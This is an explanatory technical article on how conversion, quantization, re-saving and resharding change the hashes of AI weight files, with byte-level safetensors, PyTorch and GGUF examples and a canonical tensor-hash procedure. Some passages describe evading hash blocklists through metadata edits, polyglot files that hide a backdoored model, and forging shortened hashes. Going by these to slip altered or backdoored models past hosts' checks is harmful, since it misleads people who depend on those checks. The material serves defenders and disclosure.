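# Model identity and file hashes: why conversion, quantization and re-saving break exact matching of AI weight files

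## What a file hash is and what a weight file contains

A neural network is stored on disk mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training and determine what the network computes. Developers who release a model for download publish one or more files of weights, plus a few small files that describe the network's architecture and how it splits text into pieces. To specify exactly which model they mean, people often give the cryptographic hash of a weight file, a short value computed from all of its bytes. The hash identifies the file very well but is a fragile identifier for the model, because anyone who saves the same weights with a different label inside the file, in another format, or in fewer bits gets a file with a new hash, though the model may behave almost exactly as before.

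A hash function takes a sequence of bytes of any length and returns a value of fixed length. People usually hash weight files with SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). (A 2015 edition changed only the clause on where the standard applies.) SHA-256 returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is one word or a 14-gigabyte file. It pads the input, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a 256-bit running value. The running value after the last block is the hash. A 14-gigabyte file has about 219 million blocks, and a change in any of them affects the running value from that block on.

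The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by only one bit in the standard text encoding, but the hashes give no indication that the inputs were similar.

NIST's glossary entry *Hash function* lists two further requirements for an approved function. It must be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret weight file without revealing the weights. It must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit values, but finding one by brute force would take on the order of 2^128 attempts.

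### What a match and a mismatch prove

Two files with the same SHA-256 hash contain the same bytes, except in the negligibly unlikely case of a collision. To check for a match, each party reads its own file once and they compare the 32-byte hashes, so neither needs a copy of the other's file. The hash depends only on the file's bytes, not its name, and a match doesn't show who made the file or whether the model in it is any good.

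If two files have different hashes, their bytes must differ, because the same input always gives the same hash. But a mismatch doesn't show how much the files differ. Changing one character in a comment produces a mismatch that looks just like one between two different models from different companies.

People use file hashes for models in several ways. A program can check a download by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the publisher's value; hf_fetch_model's *cache.rs*, part of a third-party download tool, does this with files from Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models. A storage system can remove duplicates by keeping one copy of all files with the same hash and replacing the rest with pointers, but *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this misses the data two files share if they differ by even one byte. A publisher can sign a release by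 listing the hash of every file in it and putting a digital signature on the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme, and NVIDIA applies it to each version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog. A host can also block a file by keeping its hash on a list and refusing any upload that matches.

Checking downloads and signatures requires a hash that changes when any single bit changes, but this sensitivity also lets an uploader get past the list of unwanted files by changing one character that has no effect on the model.

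### Three layers in one file

Some changes to a weight file alter the model and others don't, depending on which part of the file they affect. Programs hold weights in memory as tensors. A tensor is a named array of weights, such as the matrix of one layer, with a shape and a number format. Serialization writes those tensors to a file as a sequence of bytes, and any serialization format has to record three kinds of information.

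The weights take up nearly all the space in a weight file. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores them in one continuous block of bytes.

A program can't use that run of bytes without a description of the tensors. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the format, specifies a header that gives each tensor's name, number format and shape, and the positions in the run where it begins and ends. A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, at two bytes per weight, occupies 33,554,432 bytes. A matrix of 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns would occupy the same number, so the byte count doesn't determine the shape, and a program that used the wrong shape would compute something different.

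The rest is packaging and metadata. The safetensors header can include free-form text entries, where a program might write its own name or a date. These entries sit next to the tensor descriptions, but no weight depends on them. Packaging includes the container format and how a large model is split into shards, which are files that each hold some of the tensors.

Two other common containers are GGUF and the checkpoint format of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The automatic format-detection rules in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) recognise a PyTorch checkpoint as either a ZIP archive or a file in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when somebody loads it, which is why Hugging Face designed safetensors to hold only numeric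 data. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The same weights can be stored in any of the three formats, but each arranges the bytes differently.

### How a weight becomes bits

Even within the layer of numbers, one value has several spellings. Three number formats matter most for released models: FP32, which uses 32 bits per weight, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16. All three work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent, and the remaining bits give the fraction, the digits after the binary point. For ordinary values, a stored exponent E and a fraction field F of p bits stand for the number

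(−1)^sign × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + F / 2^p),

where the bias is a constant, 127 for FP32 and BF16 and 15 for FP16, which lets the format express negative exponents. The bit counts in the following table come from RISC-V's *"BF16" Extensions for BFloat16-precision Floating-Point, Version 1.0*, a processor specification.

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
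| Fraction bits | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| The number 1.0 | 0x3F800000 | 0x3C00 | 0x3F80 |
| Next number above 1.0 | 1.00000012 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| Largest finite number | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. The number 1.0 is 2^0 times 1, so its fraction bits are all zero and its stored exponent equals the bias. In BF16, the sign bit is 0, the exponent is 01111111 and the fraction is 0000000. The bits in groups of four are 0011 1111 1000 0000, or 0x3F80. In FP16, the sign bit is also 0, the exponent is 01111 and the fraction is ten zeros, so the bits are 0011 1100 0000 0000, or 0x3C00.

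The BF16 pattern is the first 16 bits of the FP32 pattern. Engineers at Google Brain proposed the format after finding that training seldom needed the other 16. BF16 therefore has the same range as FP32 but coarser steps between values. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a much narrower range.

Converting BF16 to FP32 loses nothing because it appends 16 zero bits, but converting FP32 to BF16 requires rounding. The value 0.1 has no exact binary form, and its nearest FP32 pattern is 0x3DCCCCCD. Rounded to BF16, this becomes 0x3DCD, which represents 0.10009765625. The result can also depend on the rounding rule. RISC-V lists five, and cutting off the last 16 bits would have given 0x3DCC. Converting 0x3DCD back to FP32 gives 0x3DCD0000, which does not restore the original digits.

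A BF16 value converts to FP16 exactly if its magnitude is between 2^−17 (about 0.0000076) and 65,504, because FP16 has more fraction bits. For example, 0x3DCD becomes 0x2E68. Below 2^−17, FP16 has too few exponents and may drop digits, and the smallest values become zero. If a model's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 3 in 10,000 lie below this limit, which is about two million weights in a model with 7 billion.

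The tensor description in the header must also give the correct number format. The bits 0x3F80 mean 1.0 in BF16 but 1.875 in FP16.

### One release and ten altered copies

Suppose a developer releases a model with 7 billion weights, stored in BF16 as safetensors files. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. The developer splits them across three shards and publishes the SHA-256 hash of each shard. Other people then make ten altered copies.

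1. A re-saved copy. Someone loads the files and saves them again, and the saving program adds a line of metadata, such as the date.
2. A resharded copy. Someone distributes the same tensors over six files, perhaps because a storage service limits the size of uploads.
3. A PyTorch checkpoint. Someone saves the weights in PyTorch's own format. The opposite conversion is routine: Hugging Face offers a tool that writes a safetensors file from an existing PyTorch model, and Casey and colleagues studied 43,596 of the proposals it had sent to model repositories. Anyone can trigger the tool on any public repository, so a second file of a model can appear without its developer's involvement.
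4. A cast copy, in FP32 or in FP16. The FP32 version takes 28 gigabytes and holds exactly the same values. The FP16 version stays at 14 and may alter the tiniest ones.
5. An FP16 GGUF copy. Someone converts the release for use with llama.cpp, which changes the number format, the names of the tensors and the container in one go.
6. Two 4-bit copies. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Two people run the same quantization program on the same release, each on their own machine, so here one can ask about each copy's relation to the release and also whether the two copies match each other.
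7. A noisy copy. Someone adds a tiny random amount to each weight. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 values lie about 0.0005 apart, and noise of less than half that step vanishes in rounding, so the noise has to be just large enough to push some weights to a neighbouring value.
8. A reordered copy. Inside its layers the network computes thousands of intermediate values, its hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Someone shuffles them and rearranges the matrices on either side to match. Most of the affected weights now sit in new places, and the outputs stay the same up to small rounding differences.
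9. A fine-tuned copy. Someone continues the training on new text, say medical questions and answers, and the weights drift from where they were.
10. A merged copy. Someone averages each weight with the corresponding weight of another model of the same shape.

Each of these copies fails to match the release's file hash, just as an unrelated model would, so comparing hashes can't show which copies are still the same model.

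The records people keep about models won't reliably show which model a file came from. By 2025, fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on Hugging Face, according to Lan and colleagues. When they examined 2,751,212 repositories in March 2026, only 25.8% had usable information about the model they came from. Some uploaders had copied that information from other repositories or edited it so that it no longer showed the true descent.

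Almost everyone would accept the re-saved and resharded copies as the same model, since no weight has changed. A researcher who had tested the original release for dangerous abilities would probably apply the results to the reordered copy, check the 4-bit copies, and test the fine-tuned one again. A host that had decided not to carry the model would also want to catch the reordered copy, and perhaps the fine-tuned one. Someone verifying a download has good reason to reject even the re-saved copy, because a file that changed in transit may differ in more important ways than its date. The merged copy is hard for all of them to classify, because each of its weights is an equal average of one from the release and one from elsewhere.

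## Identical bytes, and why re-saving or resharding loses them

Two files are byte-identical if they have the same length and the same byte at every position. Two copies of a sharded model are byte-identical if their shards can be matched one to one, with the two shards in each pair byte-identical. This is the strictest sense of "the same model", and a plain file hash tests for it. Copies easily fail this test because the safetensors, PyTorch checkpoint and GGUF formats each allow the same weights to be written in several ways.

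### Safetensors

A safetensors file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. The header comes next, in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the weights fill the rest of the file. Numbers are stored with the least significant byte first (little-endian), so the BF16 pattern for 1.0, 0x3F80, appears in the file as the bytes 80 3F.

The header is the easiest part to change. Its optional `__metadata__` entry can hold any pairs of text strings, and the whole header can be up to 100 million bytes long. JSON also lets a program write the same description in different ways, for example with or without a space after each colon. Hugging Face's own library, safetensors, omits those spaces. Its *tensor.rs* file (as it stood before version 0.8.0, a 2026 release) adds spaces only at the end of the header, to make the length a multiple of 8. The library also loads headers with other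 padding, and one of its tests uses a header that ends in a carriage return, a space, a tab and a line break. Someone could therefore add eight more spaces, raise the stated header length by eight, and get a working file with a new hash.

The library's own padding may also change. Hugging Face requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the library doesn't enforce this. According to the release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the reader now accepts blank space before the brace so that later versions can align their output with memory pages. If a later version does this, re-saving an old file will change its hash even if the user changes nothing.

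Re-saving can also move the weights within the file. Before writing, the library sorts the tensors by number format, starting with the formats that need the widest alignment in memory, and then by name. FP32 tensors come before BF16 tensors, and BF16 before FP16. According to a comment in the source, files from earlier versions may be in purely alphabetical order or any other order. If an old file holds a BF16 tensor named `a` followed by an FP32 tensor named `b`, loading it and saving it again with the newer code puts `b` first. The reader accepts both files because it only requires that there be no gaps or overlaps between tensors.

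The order of the metadata entries isn't fixed. The library is written in Rust and stores them in a hash map, a lookup structure whose order Rust deliberately randomises. A file with one entry isn't affected, but with two or more, saving the same model twice can give different hashes. Five entries have 120 possible orders. A contributor, antimora (2025), proposed a map that keeps its keys sorted, mainly to avoid version conflicts between software libraries. A stable order was a secondary benefit. A maintainer objected because the change would alter the library's public interface, and the highlights of version 0.8.0 mention no change to the order. Anyone who needs reproducible files with several metadata entries has to write the header with their own code.

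### One metadata entry, byte by byte

A very small file shows what the re-saved copy does to a hash. Suppose it holds two tensors of two BF16 weights each: `a` contains 1.0 and 0.1 (rounded to BF16), and `b` contains 0.5 and −1.0. Without metadata, the library's rules give this file of 128 bytes, in which the middle dots stand for the spaces that pad the header:

```
70 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
{"a":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]},"b":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[4,8]}}···
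80 3F CD 3D 00 3F 80 BF
```

The line breaks are only for legibility. The hexadecimal number 70 is 112, the length of the header. Now someone saves the same tensors with one metadata entry, which records that they came from PyTorch:

```
90 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
{"__metadata__":{"framework":"pt"},"a":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]},"b":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[4,8]}}·
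80 3F CD 3D 00 3F 80 BF
```

The new file has 160 bytes. Counting the first byte as byte 0, the two files compare as follows, with changes in bold.

| Part | Without the entry | With the entry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header length | bytes 0–7, value 112 | bytes 0–7, value 144 | **byte 0 changes from 70 to 90** |
| Opening brace | byte 8 | byte 8 | none |
| Metadata entry | absent | bytes 9–42 | **34 new bytes** |
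| Tensor descriptions | bytes 9–116 | bytes 43–150 | same text, **34 places later** |
| Padding | bytes 117–119 | byte 151 | **two spaces fewer** |
| Weights | bytes 120–127 | bytes 152–159 | same bytes, **32 places later** |

The data offsets stay at 0, 4 and 8 because the format counts them from the start of the weights, not the start of the file. The eight bytes of weights are also the same. But the file's first byte has changed, so SHA-256's running value differs from the first block on. The same 34 characters would have the same effect in a shard of several gigabytes.

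Re-saving doesn't have to change a file. If someone loads the 160-byte file and saves it with the same library version and the same single entry, the sorting and padding rules produce the same 160 bytes. The re-saved copy of the release doesn't match because the program that saved it added a date, and an older release might not match because its tensors were in a different order.

### Extra data at the end

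Until 2023, anyone could append data to a safetensors file, changing its hash without touching the header, and the file would still load. The security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in March of that year for Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group. In *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found that the library checked for gaps between tensors, but not whether the last tensor reached the end of the file.

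The auditors were mainly worried about a single file that works in two formats. They built safetensors files that were also valid as PDF, ZIP, and two other machine-learning formats, Keras and TFRecords. One program could load a harmless safetensors model from such a file while another loaded a Keras model with a hidden backdoor. Both programs would read the same bytes, so the hash would match.

Hugging Face had fixed this by late April 2023. The current reader adds the 8 bytes of the length field, the length of the header and the end position of the last tensor, and rejects the file unless the total equals the file's length. One of the library's tests checks that loading fails for a valid file with a line of junk appended and for a file with its last two bytes missing. The fix removed one way of changing the hash without changing the model, but adding a metadata entry still works and is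 just as easy.

A header can also contain the same name twice. Dahlgren and colleagues noted that Hugging Face's reader rejects such a header, Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Someone could therefore write a file that loads as different tensors in different programs. Hugging Face's specification now forbids duplicate names but warns that other readers may not follow the rule. So a matching hash guarantees the same model only if the programs reading the file interpret its bytes in the same way.

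### PyTorch checkpoints

PyTorch's `torch.save` has written an uncompressed ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists its entries. `data.pkl` is a pickle that describes the saved object, including the names and shapes of the tensors. A folder named `data` holds the tensors' numbers in entries called 0, 1, 2 and so on. An entry named `version` gives a version number, and since PyTorch 2.1.0 an entry named `byteorder` records whether the saving machine puts the least or the most significant byte first. Because of the added `byteorder` entry, the same weights saved with PyTorch 2.0 and with PyTorch 2.1 give different hashes.

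PyTorch also pads the archive so that each entry starts at a multiple of 64 bytes, and it stores a checksum with each entry to detect damage. Users can change the spacing or turn off the checksums, which changes the file's bytes but not the weights.

Older versions had a more serious problem: running the same program twice on the same machine gave two different hashes. The pickle has to identify each tensor's block of numbers. PyTorch's *Ensure torch.save() deterministic output* explains that PyTorch did this with an internal value called `_cdata`, which it wrote into the file. This value is in effect a memory address, so it can change each time the program runs. A contributor's test script created and saved a tensor containing only the number 1 five times, and the SHA-256 hashes of the saved files didn't all match.

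The fix replaced the memory value with one that doesn't depend on the run. Afterwards all five hashes matched, and a second run of the script gave the same hash, beginning 600a83cb. A small neural network was also identical on both runs. The contributor wanted this for tools that track data through processing steps, where repeating a step with unchanged inputs should produce an unchanged file.

The tests reused the same file names on each run, so they didn't cover name changes. The name probably does still affect the bytes. PyTorch's diagram of the archive places all the entries under `checkpoint.pth`, the name of the saved file, and a ZIP archive stores the full path of every entry. If PyTorch takes that folder name from the output file, saving one tensor as `first.pt` and again as `second.pt` gives two different hashes. Renaming a finished file still wouldn't change its hash.

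A model saved from a graphics card also has a different pickle from the same model saved from the main processor. PyTorch labels each block of numbers with the device that held it, so that it can put the numbers back there on loading.

A checkpoint can contain numbers that no tensor in it uses. PyTorch tensors can share one block of numbers, as a slice does with the larger tensor it comes from, and `torch.save` writes the whole block. PyTorch's documentation shows this with a slice of the first five numbers of a 999-number tensor. Saving the slice directly writes all 999 numbers, nearly 8 kilobytes, while saving a copy of the slice writes only the five, or 40 bytes. Both files load as the same five numbers. Safetensors avoids this difference by packing each tensor tightly before writing it.

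### GGUF

A GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, a four-byte version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, then a description of each tensor, and then the weights. Version 2 of the format widened counts and text lengths from 32 to 64 bits, so version 1 and version 2 files differ throughout the part before the weights.

GGUF metadata contains much more than safetensors metadata usually does. It includes, as key-value pairs, the network's settings and the vocabulary of its tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), so that llama.cpp can run a model from a single file. The hash of a GGUF file therefore changes whether someone corrects the spelling of the author's name, which has no effect on the model, or alters the vocabulary, which can ruin it. The format also doesn't prescribe an order for the pairs, so two conversion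 programs could produce files that differ only in the order of their pairs.

Each tensor must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, which is 32 unless a metadata entry sets another value, and the program writing the file fills the gaps with zeros. A tensor of 35 FP16 weights takes up 70 bytes, so the next tensor starts at byte 96, after 26 zeros, with the default spacing, or at byte 128 with a spacing of 64. The large matrices of a language model nearly always fill a multiple of 64 bytes, so changing the spacing mostly moves the point where the weights begin. As in the safetensors example, this is enough to change the hash.

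### Resharding

A program that saves large models usually has a maximum shard size, which the user can set. For example, onnx-safetensors, a tool that stores the weights of ONNX-format models as safetensors files, goes through the tensors in their current order and starts a new shard whenever the next tensor would take the current shard over the limit (*Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*). It never splits a tensor. Each file name contains the shard's number and the total, as in `model-00001-of-00003.safetensors`, a convention from Hugging Face's Transformers library.

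To see the effect on hashes, suppose that the 14 gigabytes of the example release consist of 28 tensors of half a gigabyte each, all in BF16 and numbered in order. (Real tensors vary in size, but the rule works in the same way.) Ignoring the small headers, different limits give these shards:

| Maximum shard size | Number of shards | Tensors in each shard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB (the release) | 3 | 1–10, 11–20, 21–28 |
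| 5.2 GB | 3 | 1–10, 11–20, 21–28 |
| 6 GB | 3 | 1–12, 13–24, 25–28 |
| 2.5 GB | 6 | 1–5, 6–10, 11–15, 16–20, 21–25, 26–28 |

Raising the limit to 5.2 gigabytes changes nothing, because an eleventh tensor still doesn't fit. At 6 gigabytes there are still three shards, but each holds a different set of tensors, so all three hashes change. At 2.5 gigabytes there are six shards, and none would match any of the three entries for the weights in a publisher's signed list. The small index file that tells programs which shard holds each tensor also changes.

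Joining the new shards doesn't necessarily restore the old ones. The safetensors library sorts the names within each shard as text, so "tensor10" comes before "tensor2". The weights in the release's first shard therefore run 1, 10, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. In the resharded copy, the first shard contains 1 to 5 and the second contains 10, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Joining the weights of the two new shards would give the right ten tensors in the wrong order, so even a hash that skipped the headers wouldn't match.

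Resharding doesn't change any weights, and a program that loads all the shards ends up with the same model in memory. But an exact check of the files can succeed only if the person checking rebuilds the shards with the original shard size limit and the program that wrote the original files.

### How many copies stay exact

Many people copy a model by downloading its files and uploading them again under their own account, without re-saving them. This leaves every byte unchanged, even if they rename the files. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured how common such copies are by looking for files with equal hashes across the public model repositories on Hugging Face. They did this while designing zLLM, also known as ZipLLM, a system that saves storage space on model-sharing sites.

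Of 5,688,779 files, 1,182,818 (about 21%) were exact duplicates. Removing them would have saved 0.97 of 11.89 petabytes, or 8.2%. The duplicates averaged about 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 2.1 for all files. A third of all repositories (506,337) contained at least one file that the site could replace with a pointer.

Wang and colleagues often found that users had re-uploaded popular models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B unmodified. One copied model can account for several duplicate shards, and the researchers mention that repositories also share tokenizers and configuration files, so the number of duplicate files isn't the number of re-uploaded models.

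A host that wants to keep a model off its site has good reason, given these figures, to compare hashes even though the method is easy to defeat. A blocklist would catch a user who re-uploads the original files without thinking about it. The SHA-256 hashes of all 5.7 million files would take up only 182 megabytes, less than a typical shard of a large model.

The same figures can't show what fraction of all copies the blocklist would catch, because a re-saved or resharded file counts as unique, just like a file from a completely new model. A random sample of 1,742 repositories with 20.16 terabytes of files gives some idea of what exact matching misses. Removing exact duplicates reduced the sample to 19.38 terabytes, a saving of 3.9%. The complete system, which also stores repeated tensors only once and compresses weights that differ in just a few bits from those of a related model, saved 49.5%.

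## Identical tensors, and hashes that ignore the file around them

The two small safetensors files above, one with a metadata entry and one without, have different file hashes but hold the same four weights. A hash of the weights alone would be the same for both. Several programs compute such hashes but differ in which bytes they read.

Two models have identical tensors if each tensor in one pairs with a tensor in the other that has the same name, shape, number format and stored bits. The file format, the number of files and the order of the tensors don't matter. FP16, for example, has two bit patterns for zero, 0x0000 and 0x8000 (minus zero), which produce different tensor hashes even though they are equal as numbers.

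This definition leaves out the tokenizer and the configuration, so anyone who wants to pin down a working model has to hash those too.

### Hashing the weights in a GGUF file

The llama.cpp project includes a program called gguf-hash. Its documentation, *llama-gguf-hash*, explains that tools such as sha256sum check the entire file, so they can't show whether the tensors are still the same after someone updates the metadata.

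llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* goes through the tensors in file order and hashes the raw data of each one, leaving out the metadata and the zero padding between tensors. It also feeds the same bytes into a second, running hash, whose final value is the hash for the whole model. If the whole-model hash doesn't match, the user can compare the tensor hashes to find which tensor changed.

Users can choose SHA-256, the older SHA-1, or xxh64, a fast 64-bit checksum that does not protect against deliberate forgery. According to llama.cpp's documentation, xxh64 is for the project's own automated tests, and SHA-256 is for users who want to be sure a model's tensors are intact.

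The whole-model hash covers the tensors' data as one long run of bytes, without their names, shapes or number formats. In the small example that run is 80 3F CD 3D 00 3F 80 BF, and the first four bytes belong to tensor `a`. In a GGUF version of the file, the hash would stay the same if someone swapped the names `a` and `b`, declared one tensor of four weights in place of two tensors of two, or relabeled the BF16 weights as FP16, which changes their values. But it would change if someone wrote `b` before `a` and changed nothing else. Splitting the model over several GGUF files also breaks the match, because gguf-hash reads one file at a time.

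Comparing the tensor hashes name by name works whatever order the tensors are in and detects the swapped names, but still misses the relabelled format. The program can also save the hashes in a manifest and check a file against it later. Each line contains both the GGUF file's name and the tensor's, and the program searches for the two together. If a user renames the file, its tensor hashes stay the same, but the program finds no lines to compare them with.

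*GGUF Tools*, a small collection of scripts, includes gguf-checksum, which sorts the fields of a GGUF file before hashing them so their order doesn't affect the result. It prints separate SHA-256 values for the key-value metadata, the tensor descriptions, all metadata together, the tensor data, and everything combined. Correcting the spelling of the author's name in the metadata doesn't change the values for the tensor descriptions and the tensor data. Comparing those two values comes close to testing whether two files contain identical tensors, but only if both are GGUF files.

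### Partial and shortened hashes

People who share image-generation models use several hashes of their own, some of which cover only part of the file or keep only part of the result. A popular web interface for these models originally skipped the first 1 MiB of a file, computed the SHA-256 hash of the next 64 KiB, and kept the first eight hexadecimal digits. This was quick because it read only about one byte in 100,000 of a 7-gigabyte model.

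Two models that differ only outside those 64 KiB get the same hash. Someone could fine-tune every layer except the one that fills this window, and the result would still have the original model's hash. The partial hash is also as sensitive to metadata as a file hash. Adding the 34-character entry from the example shifts the weights by 32 bytes, so the window covers different bytes and the hash changes. Files of 1 MiB or less end before the window starts, so they all get the hash e3b0c442, the start of the SHA-256 hash of an empty input.

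Keeping only eight digits causes a separate problem. Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. That sounds like plenty, but n files form about n²/2 pairs, and any pair might match by chance. Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which describes a tool for tracing where a model came from, count 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face. If each contained one weight file and no two files were the same, a hash of the whole file cut to various lengths would give this many accidental matches:

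| Digits kept | Bits | Expected number of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | about 980 |
| 10 | 40 | about 4 |
| 12 | 48 | about 0.015 |
| 64 (full SHA-256) | 256 | less than 10^−64 |

A forger has to try about 2^40 (1.1 trillion) variants of a file to get a hash that starts with ten given digits. If the variants differ only in the last few weights, each attempt requires hashing only the last block or two. A machine that makes a billion attempts per second would need about 18 minutes to match the ten digits, but nobody could match all 64 this way.

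The web interface's developer, AUTOMATIC, later replaced the partial hash with SHA-256 over the whole file in *change hash to sha256*. Because this takes much longer, the program saves the result and recomputes it only if the file's modification date is newer.

The change gave every existing file a second identifier, which confused some users. In the forum post *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, tintinbananas reported that other people's images listed the hash a87fd7da for a model and asked what had gone wrong. Someone replied that it was the right model, and that a87fd7da was its old hash and 0873291ac5 its new one.

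Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still records both kinds. According to Civitai's *Model versions*, the site stores the full 64-digit SHA-256 hash, its first ten digits as AutoV2, an eight-digit value called AutoV1, and a twelve-digit value called AutoV3. Users can look up a single file by any of these, but bulk lookups require the full hash.

Hashing the whole file caught the changes that the earlier method missed, but the hash still changes when only the metadata does. Some programs for training image models therefore compute another hash for safetensors files. They read the header's length from the first eight bytes of the file, then hash everything after the header. The two small example files match under this method because the same eight bytes follow the header in both. The programs can also store this hash in the file's own metadata, which would be impossible with a whole-file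 hash because inserting the hash would change it.

But the skipped header contains the tensors' names, shapes and formats, so this hash misses the same changes as gguf-hash's whole-model hash. It also fails to match if re-saving an older safetensors file moves its tensors, or if the copy is resharded.

### A canonical tensor hash

A hash that tests the full definition has to bring every file into one standard arrangement first. This can be done in six steps:

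1. Collect the tensors from all shards. Leave out any that programs can recompute from the model's settings.
2. Replace each tensor's name with a standard role and layer number. A Llama-type model in safetensors calls one of its matrices `model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight`, and the GGUF version calls it `blk.0.attn_k.weight`. Both become "layer 0, attn.k". Adil and Aamir use a mapping of this kind to compare models with different naming schemes.
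3. Write out each tensor's weights row by row, without gaps, in an agreed number format and with the least significant byte first.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each tensor's bytes.
5. Make a list with one line per tensor, giving its role, shape, number format and hash, and sort the lines by role.
6. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the list.

For the small example file, whose tensors have no standard roles and so keep their own names, the list has two lines:

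```
a  [2]  BF16  SHA-256 of 80 3F CD 3D
b  [2]  BF16  SHA-256 of 00 3F 80 BF
```

Swapping the names moves each hash to the other line, joining the tensors leaves only one line, and relabelling the weights as FP16 changes the format on both lines. All three now change the final hash. Writing `b` before `a` in the file doesn't change the hash, because step 5 restores the order.

The procedure reads the model once, like a file hash. It can be faster, because a computer can hash several tensors at the same time, while SHA-256 has to process a single file from start to finish. The hashes for 300 tensors take up less than 10 kilobytes. The list is worth keeping along with the final hash, because comparing two models' lists shows how many tensors they share. If someone changes a single weight, 299 of the 300 hashes still match.

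The canonical hash matches for the first three altered copies of the release, and for the next three if everyone agrees on further rules:

| Copy | What a match requires |
|---|---|
| Re-saved | the six steps |
| Resharded | the six steps |
| PyTorch checkpoint | the six steps |
| Cast to FP32 | widening all weights to FP32 before hashing |
| Cast to FP16 | the same, and no weight outside the range in which the cast is exact |
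| FP16 GGUF | the same as for FP16, and undoing the converter's rearrangements |

The 4-bit, noisy, fine-tuned and merged copies hold different numbers, so they don't match under any of these rules. The reordered copy holds the same numbers, but many are in different positions.

The PyTorch checkpoint matches because the hash is computed from the loaded tensors, not from the ZIP archive, the graphics-card labels or any stored numbers that no tensor uses. Pickle files can contain code, so the person checking should load the weights in PyTorch's restricted mode, as llama.cpp's converter does. Some models use one matrix for both input and output, and the procedure needs a rule for cases where the checkpoint lists that matrix under two names and the safetensors file lists it under one.

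### One weight through the casts

The FP32 copy of the release contains exactly the same numbers as the original but stores them as different bytes, so a hash of the stored bytes won't match. For example, the BF16 weight 0.10009765625 has the bits 0x3DCD, which the safetensors file stores as the bytes CD 3D. In the FP32 copy, the same weight has the bits 0x3DCD0000, stored as 00 00 CD 3D.

If the procedure converts every weight to FP32 in step 3 and writes "FP32" on every line of the list, the two copies match. The computer then has to hash 28 gigabytes for the original release, although it never has to store them. The rule also weakens the definition, because it ignores the format in which a model stores its weights. This is an improvement for someone who cares about the weights' values, but someone who wants to know exactly what a program will load needs the stricter hash, since the program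 may calculate in the stored format.

Conversion to FP16 is more complicated. The same weight becomes 0x2E68 in FP16, and widening that to FP32 gives 0x3DCD0000 again, so nothing is lost. The next table compares this weight with one 16,384 times smaller, about 0.0000061, which has the same fraction bits in BF16.

| | 0.10009765625 | The same, divided by 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, in the release | 0x3DCD | 0x36CD |
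| Cast to FP32 | 0x3DCD0000 | 0x36CD0000 |
| Cast to FP16 | 0x2E68 | 0x0066 |
| FP16 copy widened to FP32 | 0x3DCD0000 | **0x36CC0000** |

The smaller weight is below 2^−17, where casting from BF16 to FP16 can be inexact. FP16 values in this range are multiples of 2^−24, and the weight is 102.5 times that step. The usual rule rounds this tie to the even multiple, 102. After widening, the last hexadecimal digit of the BF16 value has changed from D to C.

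If the weights follow the bell curve described earlier, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about 5,000 weights below this limit, and most of them would change in the cast to FP16. The matrix's hash would then be completely different, even though the other 99.98% of its weights would be unchanged. A small tensor may well be unchanged by the cast and still match, but nearly every large matrix in a model of this size would not match.

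### What the GGUF converter rearranges

Making the FP16 GGUF copy changes more than the number format. The May 2024 version of llama.cpp's conversion script, *convert-hf-to-gguf.py*, renames the tensors and leaves out a few that llama.cpp doesn't need, such as a table of constants for encoding word positions. It widens BF16 weights to FP32 and then casts most matrices to the format the user chose. It keeps one-dimensional tensors and normalization weights in FP32 regardless, because most of llama.cpp's code is written to take them in that format. An "FP16" GGUF file therefore mixes FP16 and FP32, and a hashing method that assumed one format for the whole file would misread some of the tensors.

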